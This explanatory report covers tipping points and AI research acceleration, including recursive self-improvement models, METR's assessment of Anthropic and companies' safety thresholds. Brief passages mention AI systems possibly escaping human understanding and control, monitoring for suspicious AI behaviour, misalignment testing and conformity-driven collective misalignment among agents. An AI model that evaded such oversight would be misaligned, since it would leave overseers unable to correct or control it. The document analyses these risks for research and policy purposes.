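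*Expecting the Unexpected* (Dakos, 2011) describes shallow lakes as the best-documented example of a tipping point. Water plants hold down the sediment and keep the water clear, and clear water helps the plants grow. If too many nutrients wash into the lake, the plants die and the water turns murky. Loose sediment and algae then stop the plants from growing back, so the lake clears only if nutrients fall far below the level that killed the plants.

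A short equation reproduces this behaviour:

dx/dt = μ + x − x³

Here x is the state of the system and μ (mu) is the outside pressure on it, such as the nutrients in the lake. The left side is the speed at which x changes. A slow increase in μ, followed by a decrease, has these effects:

1. At μ = 0, x stays put at −1, 0 and 1. The states at −1 and 1 are stable, but at 0 the slightest nudge sends x towards one of the others.
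2. Suppose x starts at −1. As μ rises to 0.2 and then 0.38, the stable state shifts to −0.88 and then −0.63. The unstable state moves down towards it, from 0 to −0.52.
3. At μ = 0.385 the two meet and disappear. Any further increase sends x up to the only stable state left, near 1.15.
4. If μ now returns to 0.38, x stays near 1.15. Even at μ = 0, it settles at 1 and not at −1, where it began. It drops back only when μ falls below −0.385.

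The old state returns only after the pressure falls 0.77 below the level that caused the jump. This is hysteresis, in which a change can persist after its cause is reversed. Between the two thresholds, the system can be in either state at the same pressure, depending on its history.

*A simple dynamical system for representing climate tipping points with hysteresis* (Huntingford, Ritchie and Clarke, 2026) shows how researchers could fit a version of this equation to a part of the climate if they know or can estimate its two thresholds. The Atlantic Ocean's circulation may have two such thresholds. In the model in *Uniting Parametric Uncertainty and Tipping Diagrams* (2021), too much fresh water weakens the circulation, and reducing the inflow to its earlier level does not restore it.

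Briefly crossing the threshold does not always cause a jump. If μ goes from 0 to 0.5, x takes about five time units to climb from −1 past 0, and if μ returns to 0 before then, x falls back to −1. Huntingford and colleagues point out that a slow system, such as an ice sheet, is therefore more likely to survive a temporary overshoot than a fast one, such as a coral reef. A system can also tip without crossing the threshold if a random shock pushes it out of its stable state or if conditions change faster than it can adjust (Börner and Dijkstra, 2026, *To tip or not to tip*).

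### A reproduction number for AI research

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, looks for a threshold in the AI feedback loop. Suppose a developer makes an extra gain, which puts its AI slightly ahead of where it would otherwise have been. Burtsev asks whether that lead grows or shrinks as it passes through later rounds of development. The answer depends on three quantities:

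- **Recursive gain** is how much a small rise in AI ability would increase research productivity if nothing got in the way.
- **Closure** is the share of that benefit that survives the development pipeline. Some of it is lost when AI-generated ideas fail their tests, wait for human review or never reach the next system.
- **Hardening** is how much the same rise in ability lowers research productivity, because developers have used up the easier improvements.

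The reproduction number is then:

R = recursive gain × closure ÷ hardening

For example, suppose a small rise in ability could make research 3 percent more productive, and two thirds of that benefit survives, so the developer gains 2 percent. If the remaining improvements are 1 percent harder to find, R is 2 and extra gains compound. If only a quarter of the benefit survives, R is 0.75 and extra gains fade. Burtsev notes that Cunningham and colleagues reached a closely related condition using elasticities.

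Closure differs from autonomy. A company whose staff quickly check and adopt good ideas from AI can have higher closure than one whose AI works alone but produces results that fail testing.

### The limit set by delay

The time needed to develop each new system limits how fast extra gains can compound. If each round of development takes τ (tau) years and multiplies an extra gain by R, the gain can grow at a rate of at most ln R ÷ τ. With R = 2 and a six-month cycle, that is 0.69 ÷ 0.5, or about 1.39 a year, so the gain at best doubles every six months. Total ability need not double in that time, because the rate applies only to the extra gain.

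Adding chips and researchers brings growth closer to this limit but never past it. Suppose that, without feedback, a lead would shrink by half in about eight months as the work got harder. With R = 2 and the same six-month cycle, the lead would double about every 16 months. Making all the research ten times as fast would cut the doubling time to about seven months, but no further speedup could bring it below six. For the lead to grow faster than that, developers would have to shorten the cycle.

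### Scenarios from 72 years to under six months

Burtsev runs the model with several strengths of recursive gain. He sets present ability at 0, AGI at 0.5, superintelligence at 0.8 and the limit of current methods at 1, and he uses a delay of six months. He chooses the pace of research so that AGI would arrive in 2050 without feedback, roughly in line with expert surveys. His formula gives the highest value of R in each scenario.

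| Scenario | Highest R | Years until AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.2 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| Weak self-amplification | 1.1 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| Transient takeoff | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Feedback brings superintelligence forward far more than AGI because its effects accumulate. The strongest feedback brings AGI forward by less than 20 years and superintelligence by about 91 years.

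Burtsev emphasises that these scenarios are illustrations, not forecasts. Nobody has measured recursive gain, closure or hardening directly, so he chose values that would produce different kinds of behaviour. The 72-year figure is especially sensitive to where he placed superintelligence, and falls to 32 years if it is placed at 0.7 instead of 0.8. Many forecasters also now expect AGI well before 2050. The model is more useful for working out how a threshold would behave than for forecasting, and four of its results matter for anyone watching for one.

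**AI research can cross the threshold of R = 1 before the acceleration is noticeable.** When R is just above 1, extra gains grow very slowly. With R = 1.1 and the other figures from the delay example, a lead takes more than ten years to double. Even in the rapid scenario, where R starts at almost 4, reaching AGI takes four and a half years, and most of the dramatic change comes after that.

**Progress can be fast below the threshold.** More chips and staff speed up research, but they also use up the easy improvements sooner, so R stays the same in the basic model. In the smooth scenario, R stays at or below about 0.2, so feedback never compounds, but it still brings superintelligence forward by 22 years.

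**The number can fall back below 1.** As AI approaches the limit of current methods, the difficulty of further improvement outweighs the feedback. In the weak scenario, this happens well before AGI. A new architecture or training method could raise the limit and start another surge, so a transition might come as several surges with slower periods between them.

**Two laboratories can be above the threshold together even if each is below it alone.** Suppose each has an R of 0.7 from its own work, and an advance at either also leads to one 0.4 times as large at the other. If both start with an extra gain of 1, each gains 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 in the next round, which is more than the initial gain and so puts the pair above the threshold.

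In Burtsev's network scenarios, the step from AGI to superintelligence takes 2.8 years when three actors share improvements freely and 6.1 years when laboratories are closed. The sharing actors are faster even though each is below the threshold of 1 on its own and they put in 20 percent less effort than in the reference case. One of the closed laboratories starts exactly at 1. A regulator that examined companies one at a time could therefore miss the threshold. The comparison does not establish that openness speeds up AI in practice, because Burtsev chose how strongly improvements transfer between actors.

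### Crossing the threshold is reversible

In Burtsev's model, the threshold is R = 1 in both directions. Extra gains begin to compound if R rises from 0.9 to 1.1, and begin to fade if it returns to 0.9. By contrast, μ had to fall far below the level that caused the jump before the jump reversed. A government could in principle lower R by requiring slower and stricter review of AI-generated research, which would reduce closure.

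AI would keep the ability it had already gained even if the compounding stopped. In the weak scenario, R exceeds 1 only for a while, but AI stays permanently ahead of where it would have been without feedback. This model does not address the lock-in question of whether people could still slow the research by then or do without its results.

Hysteresis requires something to hold the new state in place after the original pressure is gone. One candidate is human dependence on AI. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) models this dependence with two outcomes. People who start out independent keep their abilities as AI improves, until it reaches a critical level and those abilities collapse. People who start out dependent do not recover their abilities at any level of AI ability, so making AI weaker again would not help. The paper derives this hysteresis from equations, not from observations of people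 losing their skills.

Groups of AI agents can also have two stable states. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), most agents tend to adopt the majority opinion, while a few stubborn ones never change theirs. If the other agents all start with the opposite opinion, have no built-in preference and conform with a strength of 2 in the model's equation, they switch to the stubborn agents' opinion once the stubborn agents exceed about 16 percent of the total. Removing the stubborn agents afterwards does not bring the old opinion back, because the new majority sustains itself. This tipping point concerns what AI agents agree on and has no direct bearing on how fast AI improves.

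### Early-warning signals

Ecologists and climate scientists have looked for signs that a tipping point is near. In a 2009 review, Marten Scheffer and colleagues explained why very different systems might show the same signs. As a stable state approaches the point where it disappears, the forces that restore it after a disturbance weaken, so recovery takes longer. This effect is called critical slowing down. New disturbances then arrive before the effects of earlier ones have faded, which increases the variance, and each reading becomes more similar to the one before.

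The two-state equation shows how large these effects can be. The figures below describe the lower state under weak random disturbances.

| Pressure μ | Time for a disturbance to halve | Variance compared with μ = 0 | Correlation between readings one time unit apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | 0.53 | 1.5 | 0.27 |
| 0.3 | 0.81 | 2.3 | 0.42 |
| 0.38 | 3.7 | 10.5 | 0.83 |

Most of the change occurs near the threshold at μ = 0.385. At μ = 0.3, more than three quarters of the way there, the variance has only slightly more than doubled, an increase that noisy data could easily hide.

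Dakos found one of the signals, rising correlation, before eight abrupt changes in the Earth's past climate. In *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems*, Dakos, Boulton and colleagues (2024) reviewed studies from many fields and found that most of the signals worked in the majority of cases.

Looking back at known transitions can make early warning signals seem more reliable than they are. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) shows that systems that collapse purely by chance can produce the same patterns beforehand as systems approaching a threshold. A researcher who studies only collapses will therefore find many apparent warnings, some of which had nothing to do with a threshold. To judge a signal fairly, the researcher also has to count how often it appears when no collapse follows.

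*Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) tested early-warning signals on simulated data. When the researchers set the variance signal to catch 90 percent of approaching transitions, it gave false alarms in 49 percent of the cases where none was coming. If 10 out of 100 systems were approaching a threshold, the signal would catch 9 of them and raise about 44 false alarms, so about one alarm in six would be right.

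Abrupt shifts also often occur without early warning. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) concludes that some systems shift abruptly without slowing down first, while others slow down without shifting. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) finds that when several variables interact, the warning signs may appear only very close to the threshold. The title of a November 2026 honey bee study states its result: *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*.

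These methods fit AI data poorly. The signals describe fluctuations around a fairly steady state, but AI ability is rising steeply. An analyst would have to subtract the trend first, and a wrong guess about its shape could create a false signal or hide a real one. Readings are also scarce, because a company that releases a model every two months produces only 30 models in five years, and its methods may change completely in that time.

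*Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals* (2021) reports experiments on a heated device that suddenly begins to produce loud, regular sound waves. The faster the researchers raised the control setting, the less warning they had. If AI research were changing quickly enough to cause alarm, there would probably be little time to detect a warning signal there too.

Critical slowing down does occur in Burtsev's model, since extra gains fade more slowly as R approaches 1 from below. With the figures from the delay example, a lead takes about 21 months to halve at R = 0.5 and about ten years at R = 0.9. An observer would need years of data under stable conditions to tell these two cases apart, and no AI company's conditions stay stable for that long. Measuring the parts of R directly is more promising. A company could record how much its AI tools speed up research, how many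 AI-generated improvements reach the next model, and whether each gain takes more effort than the last.

### Model or metaphor

Most uses of "tipping point" for AI don't include an equation. Börner and Dijkstra warn that the term sometimes refers to a well-defined mathematical situation and sometimes is only a metaphor for large, rapid change. They compare the term to catastrophe theory, a mathematical account of sudden change that became fashionable in the 1970s. Researchers applied that theory to fields from biology to linguistics, often without checking that its assumptions held, and it fell out of favour.

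Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) make a similar complaint about AI. They examined 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found bold claims with little support, including "speculative calculations of catastrophic tipping points". They want researchers to pay more attention to the companies, infrastructure and politics that any future with AI depends on.

The complaint applies to much of the writing. If Anyone Builds It's *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a web page that accompanies a book, suggests that AI may lack a single piece, such as long-term memory, and that something could "click" once a laboratory supplies it. It adds that feedback loops commonly cause threshold effects. They can, but a loop with an R of 0.8 does not cause runaway growth, and the page gives no way to estimate R.

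*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a slower route to disaster, in which many smaller harms from AI gradually weaken institutions past critical thresholds, until an otherwise manageable shock causes an irreversible collapse. This resembles the two-state equation with μ rising slowly until a small disturbance is enough to tip the system. Analysts should take this possibility seriously, but they cannot tell from the paper how close it is, because Kasirzadeh does not write down a model and leaves locating the thresholds to other work.

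A claim that something has tipped needs evidence about its cause. *Automated Detection and Structuring of Social Tipping Point Evidence* (2026) describes earlier guidelines for case studies, which require evidence of the feedback mechanism as well as of fast change. Börner and Dijkstra turn this into a test:

1. Before the transition, the system responds roughly in proportion to the pressure on it.
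2. During the transition, it departs from that pattern, and a reinforcing feedback loop explains the departure.
3. Afterwards, it settles into a new pattern that lasts at least as long as the transition did.

By this definition, a tipping event can be reversible, so Burtsev's faster scenarios could qualify. In those scenarios, feedback drives a burst of progress, and AI research then settles into a slower pattern at a higher level of ability. Börner and Dijkstra leave open how well their definition suits systems made up of people and technology. Their test gives a result only after the event, so it is useful to historians of an AI transition but of little help to a government that wants to prevent one.

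Burtsev's model is less open than most to the criticism that tipping points are only a metaphor, because it defines the threshold and identifies what to measure. It does not establish that AI research is near the threshold. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) proposes a sign that a transition is under way, which is the sudden failure of simple trends that had predicted AI performance well. Such a failure would be worth investigating, but a company that suddenly doubled its supply of chips could cause it without any change in R.

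## How acceleration is measured and tied to triggers for action

The effects of the feedback loop appear first inside AI companies, in unreleased models and unpublished research. METR spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's records and estimated that the company's progress had roughly doubled. Five days after METR published the estimate, Anthropic disclosed that it had met a threshold in its own safety policy. This is the best case for judging whether anyone can measure acceleration well enough to act on it.

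### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews at Anthropic and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that Anthropic could decline requests, and that METR relied on records and interviews and did not test the unreleased models itself.

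A company can use a model for research before releasing it, or without ever releasing it, so METR dated each model from the day most employees could use it. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone fit a single jump with Claude Mythos, with progress otherwise continuing at the old pace. That reading is hard to defend once the unreleased models are included. Adding the latest of them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

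METR measured ability on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It compared the rise in scores since October 2025 with the rise between March 2024 and October 2025:

| Calculation | New pace compared with the old |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95 percent interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
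| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The 95 percent interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because it accounts only for error in each model's score. The wider range comes from changing other assumptions, such as how difficulty varies across tasks, and most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. METR suggests that the figure of 1.4 may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. An unusually slow period before late 2025 could also make the change look larger than it was.

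Based on the public numbers alone, Anthropic's progress could have sped up by as little as 10%. METR concluded that it had sped up by a factor of about two because it also drew on evidence it could not publish. The METR team was not unanimous, and the conclusion covers only well-specified tasks. AP (2026) omitted that restriction when it reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

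The cause of the acceleration is less certain than its size. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. It thinks other causes unrelated to AI played a large part in late 2025, and guesses that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80 percent of it. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers described early signs of such contributions.

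Readers cannot check the 80 percent, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees Anthropic's safety policy, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. That is a fair reason to withhold a method, but it applies less strongly to a ratio, such as the growth rate of research compute relative to its earlier rate.

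### Cotra's inference from doubled progress

Ajeya Cotra, who made the 2020 forecast based on the brain, now works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. Each step of the argument needs an assumption:

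1. **Overall progress to algorithmic efficiency.** AI ability depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Cotra assumes that training compute kept growing at its old rate, so efficiency had to supply all the extra speed. It would then have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before, which corresponds to efficiency having supplied between half and two thirds of earlier progress. She widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.
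2. **Efficiency to research labour.** Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter about equally and that experimental compute stayed on its old trend. Progress then rises with the square root of labour, so AI has to multiply labour by 4 to 9.
3. **A first burst to a lasting pace.** Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. If the human staff grows only at its old rate, AI has to help more and more just to maintain the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra estimates that AI is multiplying labour by about 10.

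A tenfold gain of this kind is more than a team of ten people would achieve over one person, because team members duplicate work and have to coordinate. Cotra compares it to a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes in the outside world.

She cites as support informal polls in which Anthropic's staff reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR considers the polls very loose evidence because employees voted with emoji reactions on a messaging service.

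Cotra then lets the process continue, and a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. This requires the strongest assumption, that AI's help grows faster than the difficulty of finding ideas (r > 1). METR did not measure r, and a company whose pace of progress has doubled could also stay at that pace or slow down again.

### The case against a tenfold speed-up

In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) disputes the second step. He had largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier explainer, then noticed that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in the compute used for experiments. A company whose researchers have become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. He argues that assuming Anthropic did not do so makes AI's help look larger than it was.

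Tadepalli uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If experimental compute were twice its old trend level, software progress would be about 1.37 (2^0.45) times as fast. If software supplies two thirds of all progress, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast without any help from AI.

Cotra's own method is just as sensitive to this. The figures below are for the moment when progress first sped up, before her third step:

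| Overall acceleration | Experimental compute | Required gain in labour |
|---|---|---|
| About 2 times | On its old trend | 4 to 9 times |
| About 2 times | Twice its old trend | 2 to 4.5 times |
| 1.4 times | On its old trend | 2.6 to 3.2 times |
| 1.4 times | Twice its old trend | 1.3 to 1.6 times |

The contribution required from AI is therefore modest if METR's lower figure and Tadepalli's point about compute are both correct, but enormous if neither is. The public evidence is not enough to tell which is the case.

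A later post, Tadepalli's *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), calculates that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half if Anthropic increased research compute in proportion to AI's help. Tadepalli infers this increase from the company's incentives, not from data on its chips. Self-sustaining acceleration has to continue with compute fixed, so the extra chips count as an outside input even if AI indirectly caused the increase by making them worth buying.

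Tadepalli also doubts that anyone at Anthropic believes in a large speed-up. In his model, if AI made each researcher 7 times faster, the company would rather lose 98 percent of its researchers, or 91 percent of its experimental compute, than give up frontier AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers about this kind of trade, the median answer was to give up 30 percent of their team's compute or 40 percent of its staff. He calculates that such answers imply AI makes researchers only about 1.3 times faster, which would raise the overall pace by 10 to 12 percent.

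This question is better than the one in Anthropic's polls because a trade makes people compare AI with something whose value they know. However, OpenAI asked its researchers to compare frontier AI with GPT-5.2, an older model, rather than with no AI. The figure of 1.3 therefore excludes whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed, and Tadepalli expects the true gain to be higher. The figure also comes from a different company than Anthropic's polls do.

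Tadepalli adds that Google DeepMind's newest models have caught up on benchmarks, although many observers thought its internal models were well behind those of Anthropic and OpenAI. Catching up should have been very hard if better internal models were decisive. This is some evidence that they are not, but he accepts that a gap may remain between the companies' internal models.

Sceptical forecasts appear to have been too low, though. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Tadepalli's case is strong against the figure of ten and against superintelligence within a year, but much weaker against the claim that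 AI is already contributing noticeably to its own development.

### Abilities that are getting harder to measure

METR's assessment relies mainly on tasks with clear answers, but research also requires judgement. METR addressed this gap on 20 November in a capability update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to the rest of the title, the same capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

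METR has updated its time horizon, which rates a task by how long it takes people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which retells a report by MIT Technology Review, says METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as open-ended tasks without an automatic check. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models were weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

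Measurement becomes harder for several reasons. Timing people on a three-month task means paying each of them for three months, so evaluators often estimate the time instead. Tests also reach a ceiling. If one model solves 96 of 100 tasks and the next solves 98, the score barely changes, even though the new model may be far better at work the test doesn't include. And when no program can check the answer, experts have to judge it, which is slow, and they can disagree.

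These problems can distort an estimate of acceleration in either direction. If the tests are close to their ceiling, an index can miss a real gain, and METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly close to that point. If judgement limits the pace of research, an index of well-specified tasks can rise twice as fast while the choice of what to investigate hardly improves. The failed evaluation designs are a small sample of one kind of work, but researchers at METR and at AI companies do that kind of work when no one has specified the task.

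### From a scenario to a trigger

A scenario becomes useful for decisions when someone attaches a trigger to it. Suppose a government worries about a scenario in which a rival steals a model just before AI automates most research. It could proceed as follows:

1. Identify the action that would help, such as stronger security at AI companies, and how long it takes to put in place.
2. Find an observable result that comes earlier in the scenario, such as AI completing software projects of a certain length.
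3. Fix the value that counts, how to measure it, and who does the measuring.
4. Commit in advance to the action and decide who has to carry it out.

How long the action takes determines where to set the trigger. METR's original trend had the time horizon doubling every four months. If the security work takes a year, the horizon will be eight times as long when the work is finished, so the government has to set its trigger at an eighth of the level that worries it.

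Sarma and colleagues propose two triggers for revising plans built on long timelines. The first is AI automating more than half of AI research, and the second is AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own. Outsiders can test the second on any public model. The first is far less definite, because "half of AI research" could mean half of the tasks, the hours or the value. Anthropic had passed 50 percent by May 2026 when measured by lines of code, but was far below that in October when measured by AI's independent contributions to the most important parts of training.

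The same RAND report says safety and security measures should follow what AI can do, while help for workers can wait for observed effects on jobs. Sarma and colleagues also warn that annual assessments would be too slow if very powerful AI arrives in the late 2020s. They recommend tracking several indicators in close to real time, because no single one is reliable.

### The companies' thresholds

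Anthropic's threshold is in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for catastrophic risks. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes two ways to meet it. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic says does not seem close. The other concerns the pace of progress and has several conditions:

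- Anthropic observes or expects two years' worth of progress in one year.
- The comparison is with the pace it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help.
- It is plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or compute.
- The trend seems likely to lead to still greater acceleration if it continues.

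Doubling the productivity of researchers would not be enough, because it would raise the overall pace by much less than a factor of two.

In a 2 November amendment to the prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic stated that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In a second amendment on 10 November, it stated that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. On 9 November, Anthropic had published a safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2 stating, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. This is compatible with the second amendment, which concerns the company's expected progress rather than a single model.

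In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that this early-warning threshold had been crossed months earlier, by those models. Most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that it had not.

Meeting the threshold leads to more oversight. Anthropic plans to record critical development work and have AI search the records for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests for misalignment, and risk reports that outsiders review. The company says in its prospectus that people may no longer be able to understand and control parts of its research. These plans address that danger, but none of them slows the research.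 In the policy, Anthropic also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but says it cannot commit to following them on its own.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind published thresholds in 2025 that are not directly comparable, and either company may have revised its wording since. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 set its lower threshold at AI that helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would. Its higher threshold required either a superhuman AI research scientist or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 had one level, with no number attached, for AI that substantially accelerates progress beyond historical rates, and another for AI that can fully automate the work of any of Google's AI research teams at a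 similar cost.

METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace could meet Anthropic's threshold and perhaps Google DeepMind's lower one, but would still be far below OpenAI's fivefold standard. A government that left the definition to each company would have no common warning to act on.

### How triggers can fail

#### The measure lags

It takes time to distinguish a faster trend from ordinary variation. Suppose scores normally rise by 12 points a year and individual models score up to 3 points above or below the trend. If progress doubles, the newest model will be only 3 points above the old trend after three months, which chance could explain. The gap reaches 6 points after six months, and the research behind those models took place even earlier.

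Anthropic warned in its original prospectus that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards, and acknowledged in the first amendment that this had already happened. Its policy removes much of this delay by letting the company act on what it expects, but a forecast is harder to check than a score. The prospectus does not specify which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when, and Anthropic redacted such forecasts from METR's assessment.

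#### The company holds the data

In August 2026, Anthropic stated in the public version of a risk report that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. Outsiders learned these details only because METR had access to both versions.

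Access of this kind depends on the company. Midway through METR's work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and making models more capable. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access. It also disclosed that one of its team members had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR deserves credit for publishing all this, but an evaluator that needs the company's permission is in a weaker position than an inspector with a legal right of access.

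Sarma and colleagues want AI companies to record the automation of their research in a standard format, because outsiders who have to infer it from indirect signs will track it much less well. They expect companies to hesitate, because the figures could help competitors or attract regulators. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's more forceful suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence.

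#### The threshold can move

The choice of baseline can decide whether a company has met its threshold. Scores rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate are close to a doubling, but if Anthropic's fastest progress without much help from AI had been 20 percent faster than in METR's comparison period, the acceleration would be only 1.6 times. Words such as "plausible" and "substantial" are also open to interpretation. Cotra concluded from the public evidence that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, while researchers with access to the private evidence were still divided about July.

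Anthropic's own reasoning may also be flawed. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied on a staff survey that METR considered poor evidence because of its size and wording, and it overlooked the possibility that AI would speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

Companies can also rewrite their own rules. Anthropic lists three versions of its policy that took effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026, about one every five weeks. Frequent revision does not necessarily weaken a policy, since a rule written before anyone had measured acceleration is likely to need correction, and Anthropic publishes a marked-up copy of each change. But if a company can change a threshold, measure it and declare it met without outside agreement, the threshold constrains the company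 only as much as the company chooses. Anthropic disclosed the November decision in a document for investors, and Zinner found no announcement of it in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

A lower threshold of 1.5 would have left less to dispute. The gap between 1.97 and 2 in the August report would not have mattered, and an outside evaluator could have declared the threshold met on the July figures, even with a fair margin of error. The cause would still have been in dispute, because Anthropic was fairly confident that its speed-up in 2025 came mostly from something other than AI. If the trigger only required the company to disclose its research compute and staff growth, that disclosure would provide the evidence needed to settle the question.

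## How a transition could become permanent

If a trigger comes too late to prevent a change, it matters a great deal whether people can still reverse it. "Irreversible" can mean anything from hard to undo to impossible to undo. For AI, there is much stronger evidence for changes that are hard to undo than for permanent ones.

### Grades of irreversibility

Suppose a country lets AI systems diagnose all its patients. After five years it could still go back to human doctors, but rehiring and retraining them would be expensive. After fifty years, no living doctor would ever have made a diagnosis. Teachers would first have to learn from books and old records and then train students, so undoing the change would take generations. If humans died out, undoing it would be impossible.

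The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea of existential risk in 2002 to cover outcomes that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Both definitions require a loss that can never be reversed. A worldwide dictatorship that collapsed after three hundred years would be horrific, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could still build as good a future as their ancestors could have.

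The definitions differ on whose potential counts. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill considers a case in which humans die out but most other mammals survive. He thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation. In that case, human extinction would still be an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition, but perhaps not under Bostrom's.

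It can also be unclear whose inability to undo a change makes it irreversible. A population may want freedom and be unable to get it, while its dictator could grant it tomorrow but never does. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) avoid this problem by defining lock-in through predictability. A feature of the future locks in at a particular moment if its long-run form was uncertain before and far fewer outcomes remain likely afterwards. This definition covers both human extinction and the lasting protection of human rights. They acknowledge as a drawback that it does not distinguish a society frozen by a rash decision from a thoughtful one that is open to argument but unlikely to change its mind.

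### Arthur's competing technologies

Small early events can decide which of several lasting outcomes comes about. Economists call this path dependence, and W. Brian Arthur built the best-known model of it. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, worked out an early version of the model that he published in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. With some simple numbers, the model works like this:

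1. Buyers arrive one at a time, and each must choose A or B for good.
2. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Each values the preferred technology 3.5 points more than the other.
3. Every earlier buyer of a technology makes it worth 1 point more to everyone, because technologies improve with use.
4. Once A leads by four buyers, even people who prefer B choose A. Their choices extend the lead, and B never sells again.

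Until then, the lead goes up or down by one with each new buyer, like a running count of heads minus tails. From an equal start, each technology has a 50 percent chance of winning, and it takes an average of 16 buyers for one to win. If the first two buyers happen to prefer A, A's chance rises to 75 percent, even though neither technology has a natural advantage. The winner can be the technology that would have served people less well in the long run.

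Early events can lock in one of two competing technologies only if a technology gains value as more people use it. If each extra user makes it less valuable, for example by driving up the price of its materials, the two technologies share the market and the early events stop affecting the outcome.

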